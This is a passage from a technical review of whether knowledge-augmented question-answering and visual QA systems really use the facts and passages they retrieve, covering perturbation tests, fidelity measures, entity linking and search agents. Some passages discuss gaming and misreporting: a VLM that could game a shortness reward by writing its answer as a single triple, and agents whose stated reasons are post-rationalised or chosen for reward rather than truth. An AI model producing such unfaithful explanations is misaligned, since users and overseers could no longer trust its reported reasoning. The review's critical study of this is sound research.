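Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested whether such systems use the facts in a graph as people would. They trained two text-only systems with ConceptNet: RN, which uses attention to combine paths, and MHGRN, a GNN that can combine several links at a time. They then froze both systems, altered every link in the graph and measured their accuracy again.

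The simplest edit swapped the relations of randomly chosen pairs of facts. A second replaced each relation with the least plausible one available, so that a fact such as (Child, AtLocation, Classroom) no longer made sense. A third connected entities to new, unrelated neighbours, and a fourth deleted all but ten links in the graph. For the last edit, Raman and colleagues trained a program to choose replacement relations from implausible options only, and rewarded it when the question-answering system remained accurate.

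They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA has five choices per question, and OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, has four. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Graph used in the test | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (language model alone) | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
| Original | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
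| Relations swapped | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
| Least plausible relations | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Unrelated neighbours | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
| All but ten links deleted | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Learned replacements | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |

On OpenBookQA, no edit lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. With almost every link removed, both systems still scored about five points higher than the language model alone. The improvement therefore did not depend on the facts in the graph during the test.

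When Raman and colleagues replaced the graph's vector with zeros, RN scored 64.80% and MHGRN 66.40% on OpenBookQA, so both kept more than half of their advantage over models without a graph. Training with a graph may have improved the rest of the system. Someone who compared only the scores with and without a graph would have credited this improvement to the retrieved facts.

On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the four simple edits removed the entire benefit of the graph, which is good evidence that both systems used something in it. The learned replacements kept slightly more than half of the benefit, even though they made the facts much less plausible. The program may have found relations that have similar effects inside the network but very different meanings to people. If so, a person who reads the name of a relation will misunderstand how it affects the answer.

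Raman and colleagues also tested systems that recommend films and music. For a film recommender called RippleNet, swapping the relations left the score unchanged at 97.46, but deleting nearly all the links lowered it to 90.22, below the 91.30 achieved without a graph. RippleNet's score evidently depended on which items were connected, and the names of the connections made no difference.

They then asked three people to rate the paths that received the most attention in MHGRN, using 30 correctly answered questions from each dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original graph scored about 0.36 for making sense. For relevance to the question and answer, they scored only 0.08 on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA. The raters agreed only slightly, so these scores are rough. The scores measure plausibility, and they suggest that many of these paths would not have convinced users even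 before anyone altered the graph.

### Replacing the network with a counter

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN Is a Counter?*, investigated what information these networks use from the graph. They used a pruning method to remove unneeded parts of KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN, and all three kept their accuracy. The part that processes each node's initial vector proved unnecessary, even though this vector identifies the concept the node represents.

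The GNNs did need the types of the links and nodes, so Wang and colleagues built a simpler model from these alone. It gives each link a number between 0 and 1, based on its relation and on whether the nodes at its ends come from the question, the answer or elsewhere. It then adds up the numbers along the links in two rounds to get the graph's score for that answer choice, and adds this to the language model's score. This "soft counter" has about 3,000 trainable parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph network.

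The soft counter scored 74.48% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 73.41% for QA-GNN and 68.69% for the same language model without a graph. On OpenBookQA, it scored 70.33% and QA-GNN scored 67.80%. Wang and colleagues also tried feeding a plain count of how often each type of link occurs into a small neural network, which scored 74.13% on CommonsenseQA.

Counting probably works because a correct answer tends to have more links with the concepts in the question, or links of more useful types. This is especially likely for CommonsenseQA, whose questions were built from ConceptNet. That origin can't be the whole explanation, since the counter also did well on OpenBookQA, which has a different origin.

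These results cast doubt on explanations like the one that connects "crab" with "salt water" through "sea". The soft counter has no information about which concept any node stands for. It also performed best with only the concepts mentioned in the question and answer, so it did not need intermediate concepts like "sea".

The experiments show that a system can do this well on these datasets without using the nodes' meanings, but they don't prove that QA-GNN works by counting, because two models can be equally accurate for different reasons. Wang and colleagues looked for further evidence by comparing which questions each model answered correctly. The counter's correct answers overlapped more with those of the other GNN systems than with those of a system without a graph. However, this comparison is imprecise, since even two training runs of the same counter shared only 69% of their correct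 answers.

A counter's graph score has an exact explanation, because it is the sum of link weights that anyone can print. The final score adds this to the language model's score, so a user could see how much each contributed. But a total of link weights is a weak reason to believe an answer, much like the counts of shared neighbours that Ahab used to determine whether two things were related.

### How much the graph contributes

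Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, argue that explanations taken from the graph part of these systems are necessarily incomplete, because they leave out whatever the language model derived from the text. To estimate how much this matters, they paired each question with another question's graph. A system that relied on its graph should then have done no better than guessing.

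Accuracy barely changed. On CommonsenseQA, QA-GNN scored 70.26% with the right graphs and 69.72% with the wrong ones, while MHGRN fell from 69.71% to 69.07%. On OpenBookQA, QA-GNN did slightly better with the wrong graphs. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Aglionby and Teufel retrained the systems for each condition, so their result shows that a system can learn to do without a useful graph. A system trained with the right graphs might still use them, and the systems that Raman and colleagues froze before changing the graph seemed to do so on CommonsenseQA. But if the right graphs add only half a point, they are unlikely to explain most of the answers.

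They then tried to make the systems depend on their graphs, first by removing the direct connection from the language model to the final step. QA-GNN then scored 64.68% on CommonsenseQA with the right graphs and 60.68% with the wrong ones. Even with the wrong graphs, it did far better than guessing, because the language model's vector also enters the graph through the added node. When they also stopped the language model from learning the task, the two scores fell to 30.46% and 19.50%. The graph now made a clear difference, but QA-GNN had lost more than half its accuracy.

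Zhai and Zubiaga (2023), in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, offer two ways to measure how well the graph part represents the whole system. They disconnect the language model from a trained system, leave everything else in place and compare the answers before and after. Their first measure, fidelity, is the share of questions on which the two versions choose the same answer:

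fidelity = (number of questions with the same answer) / (number of questions)

Their second measure, consistency, compares the probabilities that the two versions give to all the answer choices. If P is the full system's set of probabilities, P′ is the set without the language model and A is the average of the two, then

consistency = λ × D(P, A) + (1 − λ) × D(P′, A)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and λ sets the balance. Despite the name, a lower value means closer agreement. Suppose the full system gives "salt water" a probability of 90% and the graph part gives it 40%, still more than any other choice. Fidelity counts this as full agreement, while the consistency measure registers the difference.

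On CommonsenseQA, fidelity was 39.8% for QA-GNN, 51.0% for MHGRN and 40.7% for GreaseLM, a system that mixes the language model and graph more thoroughly. QA-GNN's graph part therefore gave a different answer from the full system on most questions, so an explanation drawn from that part would often describe a process that leads to an answer the user doesn't receive.

Zhai and Zubiaga then changed the training to penalize differences between the two sets of probabilities. Fidelity on CommonsenseQA rose to between 95.0% and 98.7%, and accuracy stayed about the same. On OpenBookQA, QA-GNN's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 80.0%, although MHGRN's fell slightly. These results are much more encouraging than Aglionby and Teufel's, because the systems came to depend more on their graphs without a large loss of accuracy.

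High fidelity is not enough to justify a particular path. If the graph part worked by counting links, it could agree with the full system on every question, and a path through "sea" would still be the wrong explanation. Zhai and Zubiaga partly address this by removing nodes in order of their attention weights. With a tenth of the nodes removed, the original QA-GNN lost almost no accuracy, while the newly trained version lost about ten points. Accuracy also fell faster than when they removed nodes at random. This shows that nodes with high weights matter more than others in the new version, but not whether they matter for their meaning or for their links.

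An explanation that shows only a small part of the graph can also be unfaithful. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), a theoretical paper about graph networks in general, defines a faithful explanation as one that is both sufficient and necessary for the prediction. It proves that for some tasks, the smallest part of a graph that distinguishes one prediction from another can be completely unfaithful by this definition. In the crab question, for example, paths through "sea" and "ocean" might each be enough for the answer. A display that shows only "sea" would then look complete, but "sea" would not be necessary, because the answer would stay the same without it.

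### What happens when a question is negated

The best evidence for QA-GNN's explanations comes from questions with words like "not". Yasunaga and colleagues asked what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair. QA-GNN correctly chose "art supply" over "hair brush". By the last round, the node for the question gave a high weight to "round brush" and a low weight to "hair". When they removed the "not", the weight on "hair" became high and QA-GNN switched to "hair brush". The language model alone answered "hair brush" both times.

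On all the CommonsenseQA test questions with negation, QA-GNN scored 58.8% and the language model alone scored 54.2%. QA-GNN's score fell to 55.1% when Yasunaga and colleagues removed the links between the question's node and the rest of the graph. The drop shows that combining the text with the graph helps with these questions. A simple counter could not distinguish the two brush questions from their graphs alone, because both questions mention the same concepts and so produce the same links. QA-GNN's graph network must therefore do more than count, at least when it includes the language model's vector.

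The results with shuffled graphs do not contradict this finding. Aglionby and Teufel measured accuracy over all questions, so an improvement on the minority that contain negation could be hard to see.

The brush example is less informative about whether the weights explain the answer. Yasunaga and colleagues changed the question, which also changed the language model's input. The language model could therefore have altered both the attention weights and the final answer, even if the weights had no influence on the answer. To rule this out, a researcher would have to keep the question fixed, change the weight on "hair" or the facts about brushes, and see whether the answer changed.

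QA-GNN also failed on a question with two negations. When asked what you may not become if you read a book that is not dry, its answer was "interested", but the correct answer was "bored". It had answered correctly when the question contained only one of the two negations, so even if its weights respond to a single "not", they do not follow the rules of logic in general.

### Graphs for visual questions

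All of these tests used text-only questions and language models that are small by current standards. QA-GNN has about 360 million parameters, while many of today's small VLMs have seven or eight billion. The percentages will not apply to visual systems, but the reasons for concern probably will. GATHER also gives its scorer direct access to vectors for the image and question, so the scorer could identify a likely answer without using the path.

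*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, September 2026) presents VisKG, a method that trains a VLM to write its own small graph for each question instead of retrieving facts from ConceptNet or any other source. The VLM receives the picture and question and writes a description, a list of triples such as (angle A, has, angle B), its reasoning and an answer. Then the same VLM receives only the question and the triples and must answer again.

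In this second step, information about the picture can reach the answer only through the graph. This gives VisKG an advantage over QA-GNN, where information can bypass the graph. Using only the graph, a VLM with seven billion parameters improved with the training from 24.5% to 38.7% on MMMU-Pro, which has ten-choice questions on academic subjects, and from 37.9% to 54.2% on MathVerse, which tests mathematics with diagrams. Written captions worked about as well as graphs but were longer.

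The VLM can still draw on its parametric knowledge in the second step. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that VisKG does not control how the VLM reasons with the graph, and that the same graph can lead to very different results with different VLMs. Because the graph is plain text, researchers could easily test the graph's influence on the answer by changing one triple and asking the question again.

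The training also creates a risk that such a test would miss. When the VLM answers correctly from the graph, it earns a reward for being correct and another for keeping the graph short:

reward for shortness = 1 / (1 + λ × length of the graph)

The length is relative to the average graph in the training data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The VLM already has the picture and question when it writes the graph, so it can work out the answer first and write it as a triple. For the seagull picture, a graph containing only (bird, is, seagull) would score close to the maximum. Changing that triple would very likely change the second answer, so the graph would pass the test, but it would contain no reason to think the bird is a seagull.

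## Connecting the picture to the right fact

The triple (bird, is, seagull) states what a picture shows without giving any reason to believe it. Retrieved passages leave a similar gap, because their writers never saw the user's picture. Suppose someone photographs Mukden Palace in China and asks which city the buildings are in. An argument for the answer needs two premises:

1. The picture shows Mukden Palace.
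2. Mukden Palace is in Shenyang.

The buildings are therefore in Shenyang. The general form of this argument is "the picture shows X, X has property P, so the answer is P." An encyclopedia article can document the second premise, but it contains nothing about this particular photograph. The system has to supply the first premise by matching the thing in the picture to an entry in its knowledge base, a step researchers call entity linking.

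The palace is a real example from *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026). A VLM with no retriever answered "In Beijing", and when asked whether this was Mukden Palace, it replied that the picture showed the Forbidden City. If it had searched for the Forbidden City, it would have found a passage correctly stating that the Forbidden City is in Beijing. That passage might have been a faithful explanation of the answer, but a user who did not recognise the palace could not have found the mistake by reading it.

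The first premise can also be false when the system finds the right article. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) describes a question about a Swiss museum, the Musée Bolo, in which the picture shows a computer from the collection instead of the building. The argument then needs a different premise, that the computer belongs to the museum. Such cases are very rare in the benchmark.

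### Recognising a thing and recalling facts about it

Vo and colleagues measured how often each part of the argument fails. They gave four VLMs about 7,000 questions on celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals, after removing every question that any of the models could answer when shown a blank white image. For each picture, they asked each model whether it showed the correct entity and whether it showed each of three others of the same broad kind. A model had to get all four answers right to pass. If it passed but had answered the original question wrongly, they repeated the question with the entity's name in it.

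Depending on the model, recognition failed for 6.4% to 26.4% of the questions about species and 9.2% to 22.7% of the other questions. For another 13% to 21%, the model recognised the entity but answered correctly only when the question included its name. A VLM can therefore recognise something, have the relevant fact in its parameters, and still fail to connect the two. For the largest group, 36.8% to 63.8%, the model answered incorrectly even when given the name.

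These figures suggest that missing facts are a bigger problem than mistaken identity. However, the recognition check was fairly easy, because Vo and colleagues chose the three wrong names at random. It is easier to distinguish a pale tussock moth from three random insects than from its closest relatives. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass the check without identifying the entity precisely enough to answer the question that follows.

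### Searching by picture and by name

A system can find the entity by comparing the user's picture with reference pictures, with names, or with both. *Cross-modal Retrieval for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (2024) combines the two comparisons in one score:

s = α₁ × (similarity to the entity's reference picture) + α₂ × (similarity to the entity's name)

The settings α₁ and α₂ control how much each comparison counts. A high score means the picture resembles the entity, which is weaker than the premise required for the argument.

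*Ground Then Rank* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested image search on its own. The search put the right Wikipedia article first for 45.6% of InfoSeek questions and only 13.4% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions. The right article was among the first 20 results for 77.9% of InfoSeek questions and 48.8% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions. So for about half of the Encyclopedic-VQA questions, a later step choosing from those 20 articles could not have found the right one.

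A text search needs a name to search for. When Ma, Wu and colleagues asked a seven-billion-parameter VLM to name the entity in each picture, it was right for 25.5% of the Encyclopedic-VQA questions in their test. When they also gave it the 20 names from the image search, it chose correctly for 40.2%. GPT-5.2 improved from 23.4% to 58.0%. The researchers compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

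Their system, IBA, keeps the three most likely entities and then scores each section of their articles:

score = α × ID + β × V + γ × T

ID is the VLM's confidence that the picture shows this entity, V is the visual similarity from the image search, and T is the relevance of the section's text to the question. For Encyclopedic-VQA, α and β are 0.5 and γ is 1, so the picture and the text have about equal weight. A user who sees only the highest-scoring section can judge T by reading it, but can't judge ID or V. IBA could easily print both numbers to give the user some idea of how well supported the first premise is.

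Even when a system identifies the right entity, it can choose a poor section. One question shows a picture of a walleye and asks what the fish eats. EchoSight, an earlier system, selected a section about walleye as food for people and inferred the fish's diet from the bait anglers use. IBA selected a section that describes what walleye eat at each stage of life, which is much better support for an answer.

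Systems can also answer correctly after choosing the wrong entity. On questions where both systems had chosen the wrong entity, EchoSight scored 30.9 out of 100 and IBA 27.6. Some of these answers probably came from parametric knowledge, and others from facts that similar species share (two related fish may both eat minnows, for example). In either case, the passage shown with the answer describes something that is not in the picture.

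### An agent that chooses how to search

*ProMSA* (2026) points out that the entity in a KB-VQA picture is often rare or uncertain, so a single search may not find it. Some newer systems are therefore search agents, which decide after each result what to do next. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Search*, built one called DBAgent from a seven-billion-parameter VLM. At each step, it writes some reasoning and then takes one of four actions:

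- **Image search** finds the most similar picture in Wikipedia and returns the article it comes from.
- **Text search** returns the three article sections that best match a query written by the agent.
- **Caption** produces a description of what is visible, to help with the next query.
- **Answer** ends the search.

DBAgent adds each result to its input before the next step. In one example, it recognises a mountain and goes straight to a text search for its highest point. In another, it uses an image search to identify an animal, writes a caption, and uses a text search to find the missing fact.

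The best versions scored 45.8% on Encyclopedic-VQA and 49.9% on InfoSeek, while the same VLM without search scored 20.3% and 23.7%. An untrained version of the agent scored only 23.9% and 24.4%, so access to the tools was not enough. The table shows the routes the trained agent took.

| Searches before the answer | Share of questions | Right article found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | – | 69.7% |
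| Image | 25.7% | 65.9% | 56.0% |
| Text | 36.1% | 81.6% | 49.5% |
| Image, then text | 15.7% | 55.2% | 43.5% |
| Text, then text | 17.1% | 70.3% | 41.1% |

DBAgent searched only by text for more than half of the questions. In these cases, the first premise is a name or description that the agent put in its query, and no retrieved picture confirms it. The agent was usually right to rely on it, because text searches found the right article more often than image searches did. But a user who sees only the retrieved text has to trust the agent's identification.

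DBAgent answered 70.4% of questions correctly when it found the right article at some point, compared with 11.4% when it did not. This difference may be partly because some entities are both easier to find and easier to answer questions about. But finding the right article clearly matters. When Chen and colleagues gave one version the correct page, its accuracy on single-step Encyclopedic-VQA questions rose from 46.0% to 80.9%. Whether the agent uses an article it finds is a separate question.

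Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In the first, the question asks for a building's height above sea level, and the evidence gives both that figure and the height of the building's tower. DBAgent answers with the height of the tower, so it has the right X and the wrong P. A careful user could catch this error by comparing the passage with the question. In the second, DBAgent reads an organisation's name correctly from the picture, but its search returns evidence about a different or loosely related entity, and it gives a vague or incorrect answer about the organisation's product. A user might notice this too, if the passage contains a different name. An error like the one with the two palaces is harder to catch, because the picture contains no name to compare with the passage.

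An automatic check can miss the same kind of error. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the evidence supported DBAgent's correct answers. On Encyclopedic-VQA, training raised the share it judged to be supported from 42.7% to 84.8%. The inputs they list are the question, the agent's steps, the evidence and the answer, but not the picture. GPT-4o could therefore check whether the evidence supported the answer, but not whether the evidence was about what the picture showed. If a passage described a similar species with the same diet, GPT-4o would have had no way to tell.

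DBAgent's written reasons for searching also need caution. To create training examples, Chen and colleagues had a judging model compare failed attempts with the correct answer. When an attempt was wrong after the first search, the judging model wrote a reason for searching again, but was told not to mention the correct answer. The written reason described gaps in the evidence, even though the comparison with the correct answer had triggered the new search. DBAgent learned to write reasons by imitating these post-rationalizations. Its own reasons may still be accurate, since it has no correct answer to consult in use, but the training did not test them for accuracy.

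*Selection-Based Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that picks its reasons from six prewritten ones. One is that the agent recognises the main subject and already has the answer. Another is that it cannot identify the entity from appearance alone and should search with the image. Training rewards the agent for correct answers and proper formatting, but not for choosing a true reason, so it could learn to claim recognition whenever doing so tends to produce a correct answer.

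### Questions that need a second picture

According to *ModalSearcher* (2026), many search agents use visual search mainly to recognise what is in the picture, then do the rest of their searching and reasoning in text. This works only if the missing fact exists as text, but some facts are visible only in another photograph.

Ma and colleagues included 10,000 questions of this kind in the benchmark for *Beyond Entity Recognition*. Providing the entity's name barely helped Gemini 3.1 Pro answer them, and it raised scores by only about one percentage point across all the models. It raised scores by about 39 points on the other questions, which connect a person or thing in the user's own picture with a written fact.

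They also gave the model Qwen3.6-27B a set of web search tools and removed one tool at a time. Image search finds pictures that match a written query, while reverse image search finds pictures similar to the user's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Tools | Needs another photograph | From appearance to a fact | From a fact to appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2 | 41.8 | 44.6 |
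| All tools | 62.2 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| No image search | 30.8 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| No reverse image search | 56.4 | 43.8 | 45.7 |

Without reverse image search, the model lost most of what it had gained from searching, on all three kinds of question. The remaining tools could still find text, but the model often had no reliable name to search for.

Removing image search halved the score on the first kind of question, leaving it 22.4 points below the 53.2% that the model scored with no search at all. Ma and colleagues take this as proof that these questions depend on external pictures. But the loss of the pictures cannot be the whole explanation, because the model had no external pictures when it scored 53.2% either. The text that it found instead must have made its answers worse, perhaps by replacing good guesses with irrelevant details. The model scored nine points higher with all the search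 tools than with none.

For these questions, a passage about the right person may not support the answer. A singer's biography, for example, doesn't support a claim about the colour of her dress at one concert unless it mentions the dress. A good explanation would have to show the second photograph, along with a caption or other evidence that it shows the same singer at that concert. Connecting the two pictures is difficult even when the model has the right photograph. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 94.8% of the questions correctly when Ma and colleagues asked directly about the second photograph, but 86.4% when it also had to connect that photograph with the user's picture.

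Replacing the user's picture with a written description does not solve the problem either. When Ma and colleagues did this for every picture, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the whole benchmark fell from 57.1% to 14.7%. A fairly small VLM wrote the descriptions, so better descriptions might preserve more. Still, a description such as "a man in a dark suit" fits too many people to identify the one in the picture.

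A correct answer is also weak evidence that a system connected the picture to the right fact. For example, one question asks what colour clothes the person born in the United States is wearing, and if the picture shows three people, a system can guess from only three likely answers. Without any search, Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.4% when it only had to describe the person's appearance, but 44.8% when it also had to name the person. Ma and colleagues therefore require both the description and the name in their benchmark.

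*WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) trains an agent to cite the pictures it retrieves. On one of its tests, two strong models scored 0% and 2% without tools, while the trained agent scored 30.22% with them. The agent cited a picture in 20.67% of its responses, and 87.10% of those responses cited the right one. When it cited the right picture, it answered correctly 77.78% of the time. Multiplying these three shares shows that 14% of all its responses were correct and cited the right picture, which is fewer than half of its correct answers. For the others, the agent may have used the right picture without citing it, found the fact in text, or guessed.

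### Relevant pictures and useful ones

A search engine ranks pictures by relevance, usually measured as similarity to the query. *Utility-Oriented Visual Evidence Selection for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail. In its example, the user's picture shows a dog with its tongue out, and so does the most similar candidate. But the second dog is a different breed, so its picture does not help identify the first.

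Luo and colleagues propose choosing pictures by utility instead. They define utility as information gain, the amount by which a picture changes the model's probabilities for the possible answers:

utility(c) = D( P(Y | c, q), P(Y | q) )

Here q is the question, c is the candidate picture, Y is the answer, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a model gives two breeds a probability of 50% each. A picture that leaves these probabilities unchanged has a utility of zero, however similar it looks. A picture that changes them to 90% and 10% has a utility of about 0.53 bits.

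The result is still 0.53 bits if the picture raises the probability of the wrong breed to 90%. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that none of the candidates is harmful. Without that assumption, utility measures how much a picture influences the answer rather than how well the picture supports it. This makes utility closer to faithfulness than relevance is, and in effect an intervention test on a single picture.

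A VLM can produce too many possible answers for their system to calculate this quantity directly, so the system asks a small VLM whether each picture is helpful and ranks the pictures by the score for "True". Luo and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this kind of ranking also finds the pictures with the most information gain. The score only predicts a picture's influence on the main VLM, so it would need testing before anyone used it to explain an answer.

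Luo and colleagues' method works well for choosing pictures. On a benchmark called MRAG-Bench, a VLM with eight billion parameters scored 59.35% with no retrieved pictures and 57.80% with the one that a standard similarity measure ranked first. It scored 65.56% with the picture that the method chose, and 64.82% with one that human annotators had marked as evidence. The last two scores are close, but they suggest that the picture people consider the best evidence isn't always the one that helps a particular model most.

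### Combining a scene graph with a commonsense graph

Another way to supply the first premise is to write it into a knowledge graph. *KG-ViP* (Li, Ke and colleagues, 2026) does this by combining two graphs. A scene graph lists the objects in one picture and the relations between them. A commonsense graph contains general facts, including characters and plot for the paper's questions about films.

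The main example is a still from the film *Inception* with the question "Who is the man holding the cup?" The scene graph contains a man, a cup and the relation "holding", but no name. The commonsense graph contains the characters Cobb and Robert and the fact that Cobb targets Robert, but nothing that connects either of them with the man in the picture. Each graph therefore lacks one of the two premises needed to identify him.

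KG-ViP joins the graphs by finding nodes that refer to the same thing. It compares the part of the picture that shows the man with the text and reference picture stored for each character:

similarity = α × (match with the text) + (1 − α) × (match with the reference picture)

When two nodes match, KG-ViP merges them. The merged node keeps the visual details from the scene graph and gains the name and facts from the commonsense graph. A VLM then receives the merged graph with the original picture and question.

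Li and colleagues tested KG-ViP on 1,433 questions about 50 films, with another model scoring the answers. KG-ViP scored 35.44 with the merged graph and 29.80 when the VLM received the two graphs separately. Both graphs were available in each case, so the improvement came from connecting them. On simpler questions based on a newer version of FVQA, merging raised the score only from 58.11 to 60.40. These questions usually need a single fact, so there are fewer connections to make.

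The merged graph explains an answer more completely than a passage does, because a user can follow it from the cup to the man and from the man to his name. But the link between the man and the name still depends on a similarity score, and Li and colleagues mention that visual matching can confuse different characters played by the same actor. They report answer quality, but not how often KG-ViP merged the wrong nodes. If it attached Cobb's name to the wrong man, the chain from the cup to the plot would still be unbroken, and every stored fact about Cobb would still be true.

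## Whether the answer depends on the retrieved passage

Even if a system recognises Mukden Palace and retrieves a passage that places it in Shenyang, the model that produces the answer may have learned the city during training and could answer without the passage.

### How a reader combines the picture, the question and the passages

Compagnoni, Morini and colleagues (2025), in *ReAG*, describe a system that combines these inputs in a typical way. It works in three steps:

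1. ReAG compares the user's picture with the pictures or summaries in Wikipedia articles, then searches again using only the part of the picture that the question is about. It keeps the 20 best articles, which contain 128.6 passages on average.
2. A small VLM called the critic receives each passage with the picture and question, and estimates the probability that the passage contains something useful. ReAG keeps a passage only if this probability is above 10%, which leaves 5.7 passages on average.
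3. A second VLM, the reader, receives the picture, the question and the remaining passages in a single prompt, with a note that the passages "may contain useful information". It writes out some reasoning and then an answer.

The probability that the reader gives answer a is

P_θ(a | I, q, p₁, …, pₙ)

where I is the picture, q is the question, p₁ to pₙ are the passages, and θ stands for the network's parameters. The parameters hold whatever the reader learned in training, and they affect every word it writes. Nothing in the calculation requires the answer to appear in a passage. Ahab could not answer without an entry in its knowledge graph, but if ReAG's critic rejects every passage, the reader receives only the picture and the question, and it answers anyway.

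Some readers can only copy their answer from the text in their input, such as the one in *Weakly-Supervised Visual-Retriever-Reader for Knowledge-based Question Answering* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2021). The answer must then appear in that text, although parametric knowledge can still influence which words the reader copies. This reader processed up to 80 retrieved texts one at a time, and the best version gave the most frequent answer, so any single text shown to the user would have contributed only one of up to 80 votes.

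ReAG's training does not push the reader towards the passages either. In the last stage of training, each attempt earns a reward:

reward = 1.0 × (answer is correct) + 0.2 × (format is correct)

An answer recalled from memory gets the same credit as one read from a passage. The training examples also include irrelevant passages, and the reader must then produce the correct answer from the picture, its memory or a guess. Compagnoni and colleagues want the reader to use evidence when it is available and answer without it otherwise. This is sensible for accuracy, but it makes the source of a particular answer harder to identify.

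ReAG's written reasoning doesn't establish whether its answer depends on the retrieved passage. Its reader model first learned to write this reasoning by imitating another VLM, which had received the correct answer and a label marking the passage as relevant or irrelevant. In one published example, which asks for the genus of a plant, ReAG writes that a passage matches the question directly, then that the question "must ignore these retrieved passages entirely", and answers "Heptapleurum". The second statement may refer only to the other passages, but a user cannot be sure.

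### What removing the passage can show

The obvious test is to ask each question twice, with and without the passage. Suppose, as an invented example, that a researcher does this with 100 questions and gets these results:

| | Right without the passage | Wrong without the passage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the passage | 46 | 16 | 62 |
| Wrong with the passage | 4 | 34 | 38 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

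The model answers 62 questions correctly with the passage. It gets 16 of these wrong when the researcher removes the passage, so those 16 answers depended on it. For each of them, the passage is at least part of the true explanation.

The passage may still have affected the other 46 answers, even though they stay the same. The passage and the model's memory may each have been enough to produce the answer, which philosophers call overdetermination. The model may have ignored the passage, read the answer from it, or used both the passage and its memory, and all three would give the same result in this test.

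So the displayed passages were part of the explanation for at least 16 of the 62 correct answers (26%), and possibly for all of them. Reporting that only 26% of the explanations were faithful would be a mistake, and so would counting all 62 answers as explained.

Researchers often publish only the two totals, here 62 correct answers with the passage and 50 without it. The difference is the minimum number of correct answers that depended on the passage. At most 50 questions can be right in both conditions, so at least 62 − 50 = 12 of the correct answers must have depended on it. The true number here is 16 because the passage also caused the model to get four questions wrong that it answered correctly without it.

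Replacing the passage with an irrelevant one avoids giving ReAG's reader an unfamiliar kind of input, since the reader always had a passage during training, sometimes an irrelevant one. But the replacement does not resolve the 46 cases, because the model can still use its memory.

Measuring probabilities instead of counting answers also helps. If the model gives "Shenyang" a probability of 60% without the passage and 95% with it, the passage influenced the model even though the answer is the same. The researcher still could not say that the passage was the reason for the answer, since the model would have given the same answer without it. Using a passage that contradicts the model's memory makes it easier to tell which of the two the answer came from, but it also changes the situation being tested.

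Even in the 16 clear cases, the answer may have changed by chance. VLMs often choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change between two runs with identical input. A researcher would need to repeat each question several times to be confident that the missing passage caused the change.

### ReAG's results with and without retrieval

Compagnoni and colleagues tested ReAG with readers of two sizes, both based on the VLM Qwen2.5-VL. These are the percentages of questions that the larger reader, which has seven billion parameters, answered correctly. The Encyclopedic-VQA figures cover only questions that need a single Wikipedia page.

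| Reader and input | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Original VLM, no passages | 23.6 | 23.7 |
| Original VLM, filtered passages | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| VLM after ReAG's training, filtered passages | 44.9 | 47.2 |

ReAG is about twice as accurate as the original VLM on both datasets. But ReAG's training changed the parameters, so the first and last rows come from different networks. Only the first two rows show the effect of giving passages to the same network.

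On Encyclopedic-VQA, the passages alone added 18.1 points. By the argument above, at least 43% of the correct answers in the second row depended on the passages. On InfoSeek, the passages added only 4.8 points, so at least 17% did. The training then added another 18.7 points.

It is unclear how much of that last increase is due to the passages. Training may have taught the reader to use them better, but it may also have taught the reader to give the one- or two-word answers that InfoSeek requires, where the original VLM tends to write whole sentences. Memorised facts about particular entities probably contributed little, because ReAG scored 46.2% on questions about entities that did not appear in the training questions, nearly as high as its overall score. Separating these effects would require running the trained reader without passages, which the published comparison does not include.

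Compagnoni and colleagues argue that a significant part of the improvement comes from better evidence "rather than parametric memorization". The figures support this well for Encyclopedic-VQA and less well for InfoSeek.

Answers depend much more clearly on the retrieved passage when the system has the right article. The original VLM scored 78.3% on the same Encyclopedic-VQA questions when it was given the correct Wikipedia page, so at least 70% of its correct answers depended on the page. Some may have depended only on the page's title, which identifies what is in the picture.

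The researchers also compared questions for which the retrieved passages contained the necessary evidence with questions for which they did not. ReAG did better than similar systems even when the evidence was missing, which Compagnoni and colleagues count as a strength. It is a strength if the user only wants correct answers, but a correct answer given without that evidence came at least partly from the picture, the model's memory or a lucky guess, so a system that displayed the passages as its source would mislead the user.

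### Early signs on OK-VQA

Researchers had reasons to doubt the role of retrieved knowledge well before ReAG. Many of these reasons come from OK-VQA, a dataset whose questions are supposed to need outside knowledge. Five people answered each question, and a model's answer gets full marks if at least two of them gave it and partial marks if only one did.

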